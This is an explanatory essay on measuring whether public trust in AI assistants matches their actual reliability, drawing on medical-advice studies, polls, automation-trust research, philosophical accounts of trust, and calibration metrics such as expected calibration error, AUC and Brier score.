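# Measuring whether public trust in AI assistants tracks their actual reliability

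## What does it mean for public trust to track reliability?

An AI assistant is a conversational system, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers questions and gives advice in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text. People ask assistants about health, news, law and work, and some of the answers they get are wrong. Research on whether people's trust in assistants matches the assistants' accuracy draws on psychology, engineering and survey methods. It starts from the practical problem of deciding whether to act on an assistant's answer.

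Bean, Payne and colleagues recorded an extreme example in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave UK adults written medical cases to act out, and gave most of them a language model to consult. Two participants, who could not see each other's conversations, had the same case, a 20-year-old student whose severe headache began at the cinema. The cause was a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One got advice to lie down in a dark room. The other, who had also mentioned that the pain came on suddenly, got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

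Many people now face this kind of choice. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Of all adults, 16% had done so at least partly to decide whether to see a doctor or seek care. A later KFF (2026) poll found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years before.

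*How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes two lawsuits against OpenAI over such decisions. A Florida man who had a pulmonary embolism alleges that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment and nearly killed him. The family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy, who died after tapering off her medication, alleges that the advice was dangerous and inaccurate. These are allegations, and lawsuits underrepresent people who ignore good advice from an assistant, because they have nobody to sue.

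### Trust, reliance and reliability

Most of this research uses "trust" to mean an attitude in which a person expects an assistant to be right or helpful and is willing to depend on it. Reliance is the behaviour of following the assistant's advice, or acting on it without checking. The two often go together, but not always. Someone with a headache may believe the assistant and still ring a doctor because the call is free, or may doubt it and follow its advice anyway because the clinic is shut.

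Stated trust is the trust people report in surveys or on rating scales. Among people who had used AI for physical health advice, KFF found that 69% trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information, and 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider. At least a quarter therefore did both. They may have trusted the assistant without relying on it, or they may have relied on its advice to see a doctor. We can't tell which from a survey that doesn't record what the assistant advised.

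Satisfaction differs from both trust and reliability. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in which nearly all of those who use chatbots for health found the information helpful. People can find information helpful even when it is wrong. For example, a person with a bad headache who follows a chatbot's advice to lie down in a dark room may well feel better for an hour, even if the chatbot missed a serious cause.

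Reliability is how often an assistant's answers are correct on a specified set of questions. The specification matters a great deal. When Bean and colleagues gave their ten cases directly to three language models, with no human in between, the models named at least one relevant medical condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. The models and the cases were the same in both tests, so a person who had learned how well these models name illnesses would have had far too high an opinion of their advice on what to do next. (Trustworthiness is a broader notion than reliability, and on many accounts takes in honesty and commitment as well as competence.)

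A person's trust is calibrated when its level matches the reliability of the thing they trust. Overtrust is more trust than that reliability supports, and undertrust is less.

### From autopilots to chatbots

These terms come from research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories. The standard statement is Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, in the journal *Human Factors*. It opens with examples of too much trust and too little. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

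Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They place it in a chain from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. An operator's trust grows out of beliefs about what the machine can do. Trust then influences the operator's intention to use the machine, alongside workload, perceived risk and confidence in doing the job by hand. Even an operator who firmly intends to use the machine may not do so if there is no time to switch it on. Trust therefore influences reliance but does not determine it, so a researcher who sees only the behaviour cannot be sure how much of it trust explains.

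Lee and See then draw a graph with the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where it equals capability. The area above the diagonal is overtrust, which leads people to misuse the machine. The area below is what Lee and See call distrust, which leads people to neglect the machine. Later writers on chatbots mostly say "undertrust". Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, prefer that word because it draws attention to the opportunities an overcautious user misses.

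In addition to a point on the diagonal, Lee and See want trust to have good resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust. They also want two kinds of specificity. Functional specificity means that a person trusts each part or mode of a system according to what it can do. Temporal specificity means that trust changes with capability from one moment to the next.

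This framework suited the experiments of its day. In a typical one, a volunteer ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller. The experimenter set how well the controller worked, so its true reliability was known. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 papers and included only studies in which the system's actual ability was known. It excluded studies that showed only that, say, an explanation raised people's trust, because nobody can judge whether the rise was deserved without knowing what the system can do.

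An AI assistant fits the framework less well. A pump controller does one job, but an assistant will answer almost any question, so there is no natural list of tasks to score it on. Its accuracy differs between subjects, and even between two questions about the same patient. Companies also often replace the underlying model while keeping the product's name, so an opinion of "ChatGPT" may be based on experience with a model the product no longer uses.

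The largest difference between automated machinery and AI assistants is probably in the feedback people get. Machine operators' feedback was imperfect too. Lee and See point out that someone who has switched to manual control of a pump can no longer observe how the automatic controller performs. But a pump failure is usually easy to notice, while a wrong answer from an assistant looks like a right one, and its consequences may come late or never. When Ryser and colleagues asked 187 users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, whether they had encountered a hallucination (a false but plausible answer), 14% were unsure. Feedback matters for calibration. In a series of experiments, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people adjusted to an assistant's accuracy only when someone told them the right answers.

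Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, think the idea of calibration has been applied too far outside the factory settings it came from. It requires someone who can judge whether an output was correct, and a standard of correctness that doesn't change. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but distance was the wrong thing to ask about. Benk and Sokol add that talking to an AI system can change what a person wants, which changes the standard for judging its advice.

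The objection is strong for a question such as whether to leave a job, which has no agreed correct answer. It is weaker for whether a headache needs hospital care, and Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems. But even the headache question had to be made well-defined. For the study by Bean and colleagues, three doctors revised each case until they agreed that one course of action was clearly best. Reliability figures exist for questions on which experts can reach that kind of agreement, but people also ask assistants many questions outside that group.

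### Level, tracking and single answers

Trust can match reliability in at least three senses, and a person's trust can match it well in one sense and badly in another. Suppose, for example, that an assistant correctly answers 90% of questions about medicines and 60% of questions about employment law. If people ask about both equally often, it is right 75% of the time overall.

Anna expects the assistant to be right 75% of the time on both law and medicines, which matches its average accuracy across the two. But she trusts it too much on law and too little on medicines, and a survey that asked only about "AI assistants" in general would not show this.

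Ben expects 60% on medicines and 30% on law. Both estimates are off by 30 points, but his trust tracks reliability across subjects exactly, because it is higher where the assistant is better, and by the right amount. Researchers can also examine tracking across assistants, by testing whether people trust more accurate assistants more, or across countries, which requires measuring accuracy in the language people in each country use.

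Clara expects 90% and 60%, so she has both the level and the tracking right. But she may still be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. If she acts on 90 of every 100 answers about medicines and chooses them at random, she will on average follow 9 of the 10 wrong answers and reject 9 of the 90 right ones.

In Lee and See's terms, Anna is calibrated on average but lacks resolution and functional specificity, while Ben has both but is badly calibrated. Clara's problem is closest to a lack of temporal specificity, but it matches only roughly. Lee and See were thinking of machines whose capability changes with conditions an operator might learn to notice, such as the weather or poor maintenance. An assistant can be right in one reply and wrong in the next with no visible change in conditions.

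These questions matter to different people. A health ministry that wants to know whether the country is too credulous needs to know the level of trust. Someone choosing between two assistants needs trust that tracks reliability. The person with the headache needs to judge one answer, and knowing about the level or tracking helps only a little. When Bean and colleagues tested GPT-4o without a human user, it chose the right course of action in 64.7% of trials. A participant who knew that figure would have had a reasonable expectation of the model but still wouldn't have known whether lying down was the right response to their headache.

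What such a person should do also depends on how serious a mistake would be. One user whom Ryser and colleagues surveyed reported trusting the information 100% when an error would be acceptable, and more like 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. An assistant does not become more accurate because less is at stake, so the user was probably describing both an expectation about accuracy, which ought to stay the same, and a readiness to act, which ought to fall as the stakes rise. Answers to the question "how much do you trust it?" can mix the two.

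### Whose trust counts as public

A claim about public trust also requires a sample that represents a population. KFF used standard methods for good polling: it sent invitations to randomly chosen addresses, dialled prepaid mobile numbers at random, interviewed people in English and Spanish, and weighted the sample to match the US adult population. The margin of error was 3 percentage points. The poll did not test whether any answer from an AI tool was correct.

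Experiments on calibration have usually had the opposite strength and weakness. In the studies that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed, nearly all the online samples came from paid crowdsourcing panels, and 29 of the 61 laboratory studies explicitly recruited students. None of the reviewed studies took place in the field. The search for studies ended in November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, so the review describes the earlier research that studies of assistants built on.

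A larger sample does not solve the problem. Ryser and colleagues recruited 192 people through their university's channels, LinkedIn and email. The number and variety of respondents do not justify treating the results as representative of people from similar cultural backgrounds, though the researchers argued that they do. Among the users in their sample, 82% already knew about hallucinations, and a random sample of adults might look quite different.

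Measured trust also depends on whether "the public" includes people who do not use assistants. KFF found that 69% of users trusted AI for health information, compared with 18% of people who had not used it for physical health advice. Weighted by group size, the average is about a third of all adults, which describes neither group. If more people started using assistants and answered as current users do, the national figure would rise even if no assistant had become more accurate. But a study of users alone would presumably miss some of the people who undertrust assistants, because they have stayed away from them.

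The experiment by Bean and colleagues comes closer than most to meeting all these demands at once. It measured accuracy, collected ratings of trust in language models, and balanced its 1,298 participants to resemble the UK's adult population. But they were online participants acting out someone else's illness, at no risk to themselves.

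## Is an accurate assistant the same as a trustworthy one?

Accuracy is a kind of competence. When Bean and colleagues counted how often a model chose the right course of action, they measured how good it was at one task. Philosophers mostly think that being trustworthy takes more than competence. A surgeon with excellent results may still recommend operations because each one earns her a fee, and her patients would be wise not to trust her advice. The main philosophical accounts differ on what such a surgeon lacks, so researchers would look for different things depending on which account they used.

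### Trusting and merely relying

Much of the modern debate starts from *Trust and Antitrust*, a 1986 article by the philosopher Annette Baier. She writes that "we can still rely where we no longer trust," and gives the example of a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. Its customers may have nowhere else to go, so they keep buying there, but with suspicion.

According to Baier, the customers have lost confidence in other people's good will. We can depend on people's habits, fears or greed without trusting them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but not betrayed. Reliance and trust often mix. A customer may rely on the shopkeeper's concern for profit to make him guard against poisoners, and also trust him to want his customers unharmed. As a first approximation, Baier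 defines trust as accepting that another person could harm us through malice or indifference, without expecting them to.

Being trustworthy takes more than good will. Baier's example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. He means well, but he has taken on more than the parents entrusted to him. Competence matters too. In *Trust*, a later series of lectures, Baier includes both good will and competence in what a trusting person believes about the other. A person can also rely on someone's good will without trusting them. The philosopher Cogley gives the example of a trickster like Bernie Madoff, who could rely on your good will to draw you into his scheme.

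The political scientist Russell Hardin bases trust on self-interest, whereas Baier bases it on good will. In a passage from his 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness*, quoted by the research project InterPARES Trust, Hardin says we trust people who want their relationship with us to continue, because that gives them a selfish reason to look after our interests. In his words, "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests". On this view, trust is a belief about another person's incentives. A shopkeeper's wish to keep his customers can therefore be a reason to trust him for Hardin, but is only a reason to rely on him for Baier. On both accounts, Kant's neighbours relied on him without trusting him, because he did not take his walk with their interests in mind.

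Katherine Hawley, also a philosopher, thought that trust should be explained by commitments rather than motives. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* summarises her account, you trust someone to do something when you believe they have a commitment to do it and rely on them to meet it, and you distrust them when you believe they have the commitment but don't rely on them. Suppose a colleague always brings too much lunch to work and you eat the leftovers. You rely on the colleague, but you have no complaint if one day there are no leftovers. If the two of you regularly eat together, and the colleague has described tomorrow's lunch while you said how much you were looking forward to it, you might reasonably expect an apology if there was none for you.

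Sometimes neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. *Trust, Distrust, and Epistemic Injustice* (Hawley, 2016) gives the example of a neighbour who never offered to write Hawley's book chapter. Hawley therefore neither trusts nor distrusts the neighbour to write it.

Hawley also remarks that we assume a trustworthy person can judge her own competence and will offer information only on matters where she is competent. Suppose two assistants each answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly. On the remaining ten, the first says it has no reliable answer, while the second confidently gives false answers. Both score 90% on a test that counts only correct answers, but the second falls well short of Hawley's standard. So two equally accurate assistants can differ in trustworthiness, even if we ignore their motives.

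### More trust, or better-placed trust?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued for more than twenty years against making more trust the goal, as politicians and companies often talk as if it should be. In *What we don't understand about trust*, a 2013 talk transcribed by VoiceTube, she called it "a stupid aim". She wanted more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy. The savers who gave Madoff their money, for example, had trusted too much.

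O'Neill's complaint about opinion polls follows from this. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), a set of excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, examines the evidence for a supposed crisis of trust in British institutions. Much of it came from polls that asked people whether they trusted, say, doctors or the police. But someone might trust their GP to deal with a sore throat and not with a heart attack. To answer the pollster, they have to average these judgements, and the average hides how carefully they made them.

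She also doubted that the answers matched people's behaviour. Britons who told pollsters that they mistrusted companies and public bodies went on drinking tap water and having operations in public hospitals. People who really mistrust tap water buy bottled water or boil it. O'Neill admitted that behaviour is poor evidence where people have no alternative, but she thought words were poor evidence there too, because people can express mistrust without giving anything up.

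The most important objection for AI assistants is simpler. In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness*, O'Neill is puzzled that so much research studies people's trust without addressing whether what they trust is trustworthy. For example, KFF found that most people who used AI for physical health advice trusted it for health information. Whether that is welcome or worrying depends on whether the tools deserve that much trust.

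I think polls can still be useful, and O'Neill's argument is consistent with that. KFF's poll did at least name a task, although "health information" covers both sore throats and heart attacks. If someone also measured how reliable the tools were on the same task, the poll would supply half of the comparison O'Neill wants.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

On Baier's and Hawley's accounts, it seems that people can rely on an AI assistant but cannot trust it, because trust requires good will or a commitment on the other side and a language model has neither. Some philosophers call talk of trustworthy AI a "category error" for this reason. Hawley trusts her friend to turn up for coffee and relies on the coffee to keep her awake. She may resent the friend for not coming, but it would be a confusion to resent the coffee. Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote in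 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". By artificial agents she apparently meant firms and governments, since she contrasted them with machinery.

*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Google, which makes Gemini, collects several replies. One is that many people know they are dealing with a machine and still experience the relationship as one of trust. This shows that the attitude exists, so a survey can measure it, but not that it is an appropriate attitude to have toward a machine.

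Another reply, which seems weak, is that the concept of trust can apply to AI systems because they are unpredictable and uncertainty is part of trust. On this view, reliance suits things that behave with law-like regularity, and AI systems are too complex and opaque for that. But the weather is uncertain too, and nobody thinks it betrays us. Manzini and colleagues themselves accept that an AI system cannot truly betray anyone.

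The philosopher Paul Faulkner distinguishes two kinds of trust. In predictive trust, a person relies on someone, believes they will do what is needed, and is disappointed if they don't. Affective trust adds the expectation that the other person ought to prove dependable and will do so because they ought to. Only affective trust can end in betrayal. Research on calibration needs only predictive trust, which people can have in a machine.

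The dispute still matters for questionnaires because respondents may answer in either sense. Many trust scales draw on research about trust between people, which divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) notes that ability applies fairly well to software but the other two apply badly. If a scale averages all three, there is no obvious accuracy figure to compare its score with.

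### Trusting the company behind the assistant

In a footnote to her coffee example, Hawley says she could not reasonably resent the coffee, but she might resent the barista who gave her decaf by mistake. This distinction applies well to AI assistants, because a company chose how to train, advertise and make money from them.

Manzini and colleagues therefore argue that users' trust, or lack of it, applies to both the assistant and its developer. They assess each on competence, meaning the ability to do what users expect, and alignment, meaning fit with the user's values and interests. An assistant might be very good at searching for flights but fail on alignment if its developer designed it to favour airlines in return for payment. It would still get a perfect score on a test of whether the flights exist and the prices are right.

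Hardin's account applies easily to the companies that develop AI assistants, because they have incentives even if language models do not. A developer wants its users to come back, which gives it some reason to serve them well. But users come back when they are satisfied, and they can be satisfied with a wrong answer if they never discover the error. The incentive to serve them well is therefore probably stronger for tasks such as writing a spreadsheet formula, where errors soon show, than for health advice, where they may not.

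There is also dispute over whether people can trust a company or only rely on it. According to *Trusting groups* (2023), Hawley herself doubted that they can trust one, because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance did not apply to groups. The paper replies that groups can have commitments, and that these are enough to ground the distinction. This is plausible for a company that has made public promises about its product, though a vague slogan would hardly count as a promise.

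Some philosophers prefer the term "confidence" rather than "trust" in such cases. A patient who knows nothing about the motives of a hospital's staff may still be confident of decent care because of professional licences and the law. Manzini and colleagues see a role for similar outside checks on AI developers, especially since a company knows far more than its users about how its assistant works. Better evidence from such checks would reduce the need for trust.

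### Warranted trust and the lucky match

Even if we consider only accuracy and not motives, trust can match reliability for the wrong reason. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) address this in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* by asking what causes the trust.

"Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence" borrows Hawley's idea that trust concerns a commitment, which the paper calls a contract. The contract states what the user expects of the system, such as correct answers, privacy or equal treatment of different groups. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping to it. This definition does not require good will, and it places the obligation on the developer.

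The contract has to be explicit because overall accuracy can mislead. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly only 50% of the time, no better than chance. If an explanation reveals a pattern in its errors, a user can still have good reason to trust it on the cases it handles well.

On one definition, trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether changing the system's capability would change the trust. Suppose someone trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Well-funded developers may produce both good interfaces and good models, so the two often go together. But if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same, the person would trust it just as much, so their trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent.

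For example, Dana expects every assistant to be right 90% of the time. She has never checked one, and she happens to use an assistant that is right 90% of the time. Emil uses the same assistant and also expects 90%, but he got his figure by checking a few dozen answers against a reference book. A survey that compared their expectations with the assistant's accuracy would find both of them perfectly calibrated. The difference appears only when the assistant's reliability varies and Emil has had time to check again:

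| Assistant's reliability | Dana expects | Emil expects |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 97% |

When reliability falls from 90% to 60%, Emil's expectation falls by 25 points, while Dana's stays the same and is now 30 points too high. Something similar could happen outside a laboratory when a company replaces the model behind its product. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) distinguishes appropriate trust from warranted trust. Dana's original trust was appropriate because it matched the assistant's reliability, but it was not warranted.

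Trust can also be warranted but badly calibrated. This would be true of Ben if his expectations were always 30 points too low, but he lowered them further whenever the assistant got worse. A study therefore has to check both whether people's trust matches the assistant's reliability and what causes that trust.

Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring a person's trust in a system, making the system better or worse, and then measuring the trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. Later experiments have varied assistants' reliability in much the same way, but their results need careful reading. If the weakened model also writes clumsier sentences, trust may fall because of the style, so researchers have to keep the presentation constant.

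The procedure can also miss warranted trust. Many people form their opinion of an assistant from published tests or expert advice, and Jacovi and colleagues accept these as good grounds for trust when the tests are sound. If researchers secretly weaken the model for an afternoon, a participant who relies on last month's test results may not change her mind, even though she would have if those results had been worse. To detect such trust, researchers would have to vary the published evidence along with the model.

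Jacovi and colleagues add that trust requires risk. If people already know the answer to a question, or lose nothing when the system gets it wrong, asking whether they trust the system measures very little. This is a problem for experiments in which volunteers act out other people's illnesses.

### Is calibrated trust a good aim?

O'Neill's well-placed trust and the engineers' calibrated trust are similar ideas, and both assume that it is worth trying to match trust to what deserves it. Benk and Sokol, who described the hiker who took the shorter path and got hurt, argue in their 2026 paper that calibration is a poor aim for many of the decisions people now bring to AI.

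Decision theorists distinguish small-world problems from large-world problems. In a small-world problem, such as a bet on a roulette wheel, the options and their possible consequences can all be listed, and any missing probabilities are knowable. In a large-world problem, such as choosing a career, nobody can list everything that might happen, and the person choosing may not be sure what they want. Calibration requires a correct answer, which large-world problems seldom have.

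Benk and Sokol also point out that following an AI recommendation is a form of delegation, which is only one way of handling uncertainty. The hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or called someone more experienced. Calibration helps the hiker decide whether to let the tool choose a path, but it doesn't help them notice that choosing one right away might be a mistake.

*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* takes nearly the opposite position.

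A 2025 paper calls calibration a necessary condition for the most appropriate decision. The researchers built an indicator of when to follow an AI's advice, using an algorithm that learns by trial and error which choice works best in which circumstances. The indicator earned higher rewards on data from earlier experiments. But those experiments had outcomes that could be scored, so the result supports calibration in the cases where Benk and Sokol already accept it.

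A person doesn't always need calibrated trust to decide well whether to rely on an assistant. Suppose a woman will follow an assistant's advice on a mild rash if the advice is more likely right than wrong, and the assistant is right 80% of the time. She makes the same choice whether she expects it to be right 60%, 80% or 95% of the time. But if a mistake would be serious enough that she should act only on advice that is at least 90% reliable, expecting 95% would lead her to follow advice she shouldn't. A calibrated person avoids this error at any level of risk, so calibration is worth having even though many single decisions don't require it.

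The hiker example is less damaging to Lee and See's account than it first appears, because they already wanted trust to be specific to each function. A hiker who trusted the tool about distance but not about shelter would have met their standard. The remaining objection is that a person can trust a tool to exactly the right degree and still ask it the wrong question. Benk and Sokol concede that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful after a head injury, however sound the reasoning behind it.

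*CRiDiT* (2026) describes a practical problem with a system that adjusts trust while people use an AI tool. The system computed one score for the tool's trustworthiness and another for the user's trust, then acted on the difference. Every session began with a reading of undertrust, before the user had interacted with the tool, because the trustworthiness score drew on a wide range of performance and risk metrics and the trust score on a much narrower set of signals. Calibration may be a reasonable aim for questions with checkable answers, but a gap between two scores is evidence of miscalibration only if both measure the same thing.

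### What to measure besides accuracy

Each account of trustworthiness requires evidence that an accuracy score doesn't provide. Researchers could collect some of it by adding a few questions to surveys, but the rest would take an experiment or an investigation of the company.

| Account | What a study should also measure | One way to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Baier | Whether users count on good will, and whether the developer has any towards them | Ask people who received bad advice whether they felt betrayed or only disappointed |
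| Hardin | Whether the developer gains by serving users well | Compare recommendations that earn the company money with those that do not |
| Hawley | What the developer has committed itself to, and whether the assistant answers beyond its competence | Compare public promises with users' beliefs, and count false answers separately from admissions of ignorance |
| O'Neill | Trust in particular tasks, and the evidence users have for it | Ask about sore throats and heart attacks separately, and test the assistant on both |
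| Manzini and colleagues | Competence and alignment, for both assistant and developer | Ask about the product and the company in separate questions, and audit both |
| Jacovi and colleagues | Whether trust changes with capability when something is at stake | Change the model's accuracy, keep its style the same, and measure trust before and after |
| Benk and Sokol | Whether the person framed the decision well | Record which options and goals people considered before they asked for advice |

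## How can the match between trust and reliability be expressed as a number?

To compare trust with reliability, a researcher needs both in the same units. Reliability is a percentage, but survey questions about trust usually have answers such as "a fair amount" or "4 out of 5", and there is no correct way to convert these to percentages. A 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 could mean 80%, because four is 80% of five, or 75%, because 4 is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. Two people who both choose 4 may also have different expectations, with one expecting the assistant to be right 70% of the time and the other 95%.

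### Asking for trust in the units of accuracy

Rating trust from 0 to 100 does not by itself make it comparable with accuracy. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), participants used sliders to rate how much they agreed with statements, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("to a great degree"). The same questionnaire told them that the AI was 80% accurate and asked whether they thought this was low, average or high for the task. Someone who thought 80% was excellent for a hard task might reasonably set a trust slider to 95 without overtrusting the AI, because the 95 is not an estimate of accuracy.

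A better question is how many of 100 answers would be correct. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar question. After 160 rounds with an AI that predicted whether people were under or over 21, participants used a slider to estimate how often its predictions had been right, from 0% to 100% of the time. They then rated their confidence in their own beliefs from 0 ("not confident") to 100 ("extremely confident"). Only the estimate of how often the AI was right can be compared with its actual record.

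For an assistant, the question also has to name the product and the subject, for example "Out of 100 questions about the side effects of common medicines, how many would ChatGPT answer correctly?" A pollster can ask this of anyone, including people who have never used ChatGPT. This question measures the level of trust, but not whether people would recognise the wrong answers. To measure that, researchers have to show people particular answers and ask about each one. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues did this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), with 301 US participants who each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

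Many experiments on automation avoid the problem of units by comparing trust ratings with each other. Wischnewski and colleagues found that researchers most often tested whether people gave higher ratings to a reliable system than to an unreliable one. Suppose people rate their trust in a system that is right 90% of the time at 5.5 out of 7, and their trust in one that is right 60% of the time at 4.5. They have noticed the difference, but they may still trust both systems too much or both too little.

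Some of the reviewed studies used correlations between trust and capability instead. A correlation uses more of the data but also ignores the level of trust. Ben expected 60% on medicines and 30% on law when the true figures were 90% and 60%, yet he would get a perfect correlation. So would someone who expected 100% and 10%, which greatly overstates the difference between the subjects.

### Paying people for honest estimates

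People asked for a percentage may answer carelessly, or give a low figure to seem sceptical. Economists often discourage this by paying participants for accurate estimates, but an obvious choice of payment scheme can make the answers worse.

Paying participants according to how far their estimates are from the outcome can reward them for exaggerating. Suppose a researcher asks a participant how likely an answer is to be correct, and pays her £10 minus 10p for every percentage point between her estimate and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 100% and a wrong one as 0%. She thinks the answer is 80% likely to be correct. If she says 80%, she loses £2 when it is correct and £8 when it is wrong, so she earns £6.80 on average. If she says 100%, she loses nothing when it is correct and £10 when it is wrong, so she earns £8.00 on average.

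A proper scoring rule is a payment scheme under which people maximise their expected reward by reporting what they believe. The best-known one uses the square of the error, which is the difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If the researcher pays £10 × (1 − error²), a participant who believes the probability is 80% can expect £8.40 for saying 80%, and £8.00 for saying either 60% or 100%. Someone who believes p and reports r loses an average of £10 × (r − p)² compared with reporting p, and this loss is zero only if the report is honest.

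This works if people care only about the average payment. A cautious participant might say 50%, because that guarantees £7.50 whether the answer is correct or not. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, the economists Hossain and Okui address this by giving the participant the larger of two fixed prizes if her error score, such as the squared error, is below a randomly drawn number, and the smaller one otherwise. Because there are only two possible payments, she does best to maximise her chance of the larger one, whatever her attitude to risk, and she does so by reporting honestly.

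Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that, contrary to the theory, participants reported less truthfully under this rule when they had information about how it paid, and their reports moved towards the centre of the scale. An earlier version, *Belief Elicitation*, gives error rates above 40% when the researchers explained the incentives. The experimenters had told participants the probability they were asked to report, so the errors did not come from ignorance. A *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the bias towards the centre, but it reanalysed the original laboratory data rather than collecting new data.

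This bias could seriously distort the results of a study of trust in assistants. If people believe that an assistant is right 95% of the time but report 80%, a researcher will find undertrust that doesn't exist. Paying may also be unnecessary. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, compared complex payment schemes with simple unpaid questions in an online experiment. According to a summary of the paper, the payment schemes' theoretical advantages did not always produce better data. A clear unpaid question about a percentage therefore seems a reasonable choice for a large public survey.

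### Level, calibration and discrimination

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Two users estimate the probability that each answer is correct. User A says 80% every time. User B says 95% for each of the 80 right answers and 60% for each of the 20 wrong ones.

The simplest measure is the signed gap, which is average expected accuracy minus actual accuracy. User A's gap is zero. User B's average expectation is 88%, so his gap is +8 points, which is mild overtrust. A negative gap would mean undertrust. Researchers can also decide how large a gap must be to matter. *CRiDiT* describes a system that classes a user as well calibrated if the gap between the system's two scores is within a set threshold, and recommends a lower threshold where the risks are higher.

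The signed gap can be zero when large errors cancel out. Expected calibration error (ECE) deals with this by first sorting the answers into groups, called bins, according to how likely the user thought they were to be correct. In each bin, the researcher compares the average expectation with the share of answers that were correct, and ignores the sign of the difference. The calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

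ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |expected_b − correct_b|

Here N is the total number of answers and n_b is the number in bin b. User A's answers are all in one bin. He expected 80% of them to be correct and 80% were, so his calibration error is 0. User B's answers are in two bins. He expected 95% of the 80 answers in the first bin to be correct and all of them were, a difference of 0.05. He expected 60% of the 20 answers in the second bin to be correct and none were, a difference of 0.60. His calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16.

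User A is perfect by this measure and User B is not, but User A cannot tell which answers are wrong. Discrimination is the ability to trust right answers more than wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. To draw the curve, a researcher supposes that the user accepts every answer above some level of confidence, then varies that level and plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted. The AUC equals the probability that the user had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half.

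There are 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs in the example. User A gives both answers 80% in every pair, so his AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. User B gives the right answer more confidence in every pair, so his is 1.0. (The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print leaves out the half for ties. Applied literally, it would give User A a score of 0.)

Values between 0.5 and 1 are harder to interpret. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a language model's confidence in its own answers. The model was wrong 25% of the time, and its confidence had an AUC of 0.71. Reducing the error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers would mean withholding 52% of the correct ones. A person who judged answers with the same skill would have to reject about as many. An AUC of 0.7 therefore would not let someone use an unreliable assistant safely without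 losing much of the benefit.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. User A scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, and User B scores 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.074.

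| Measure | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | 0 | +8 points |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.16 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.074 |

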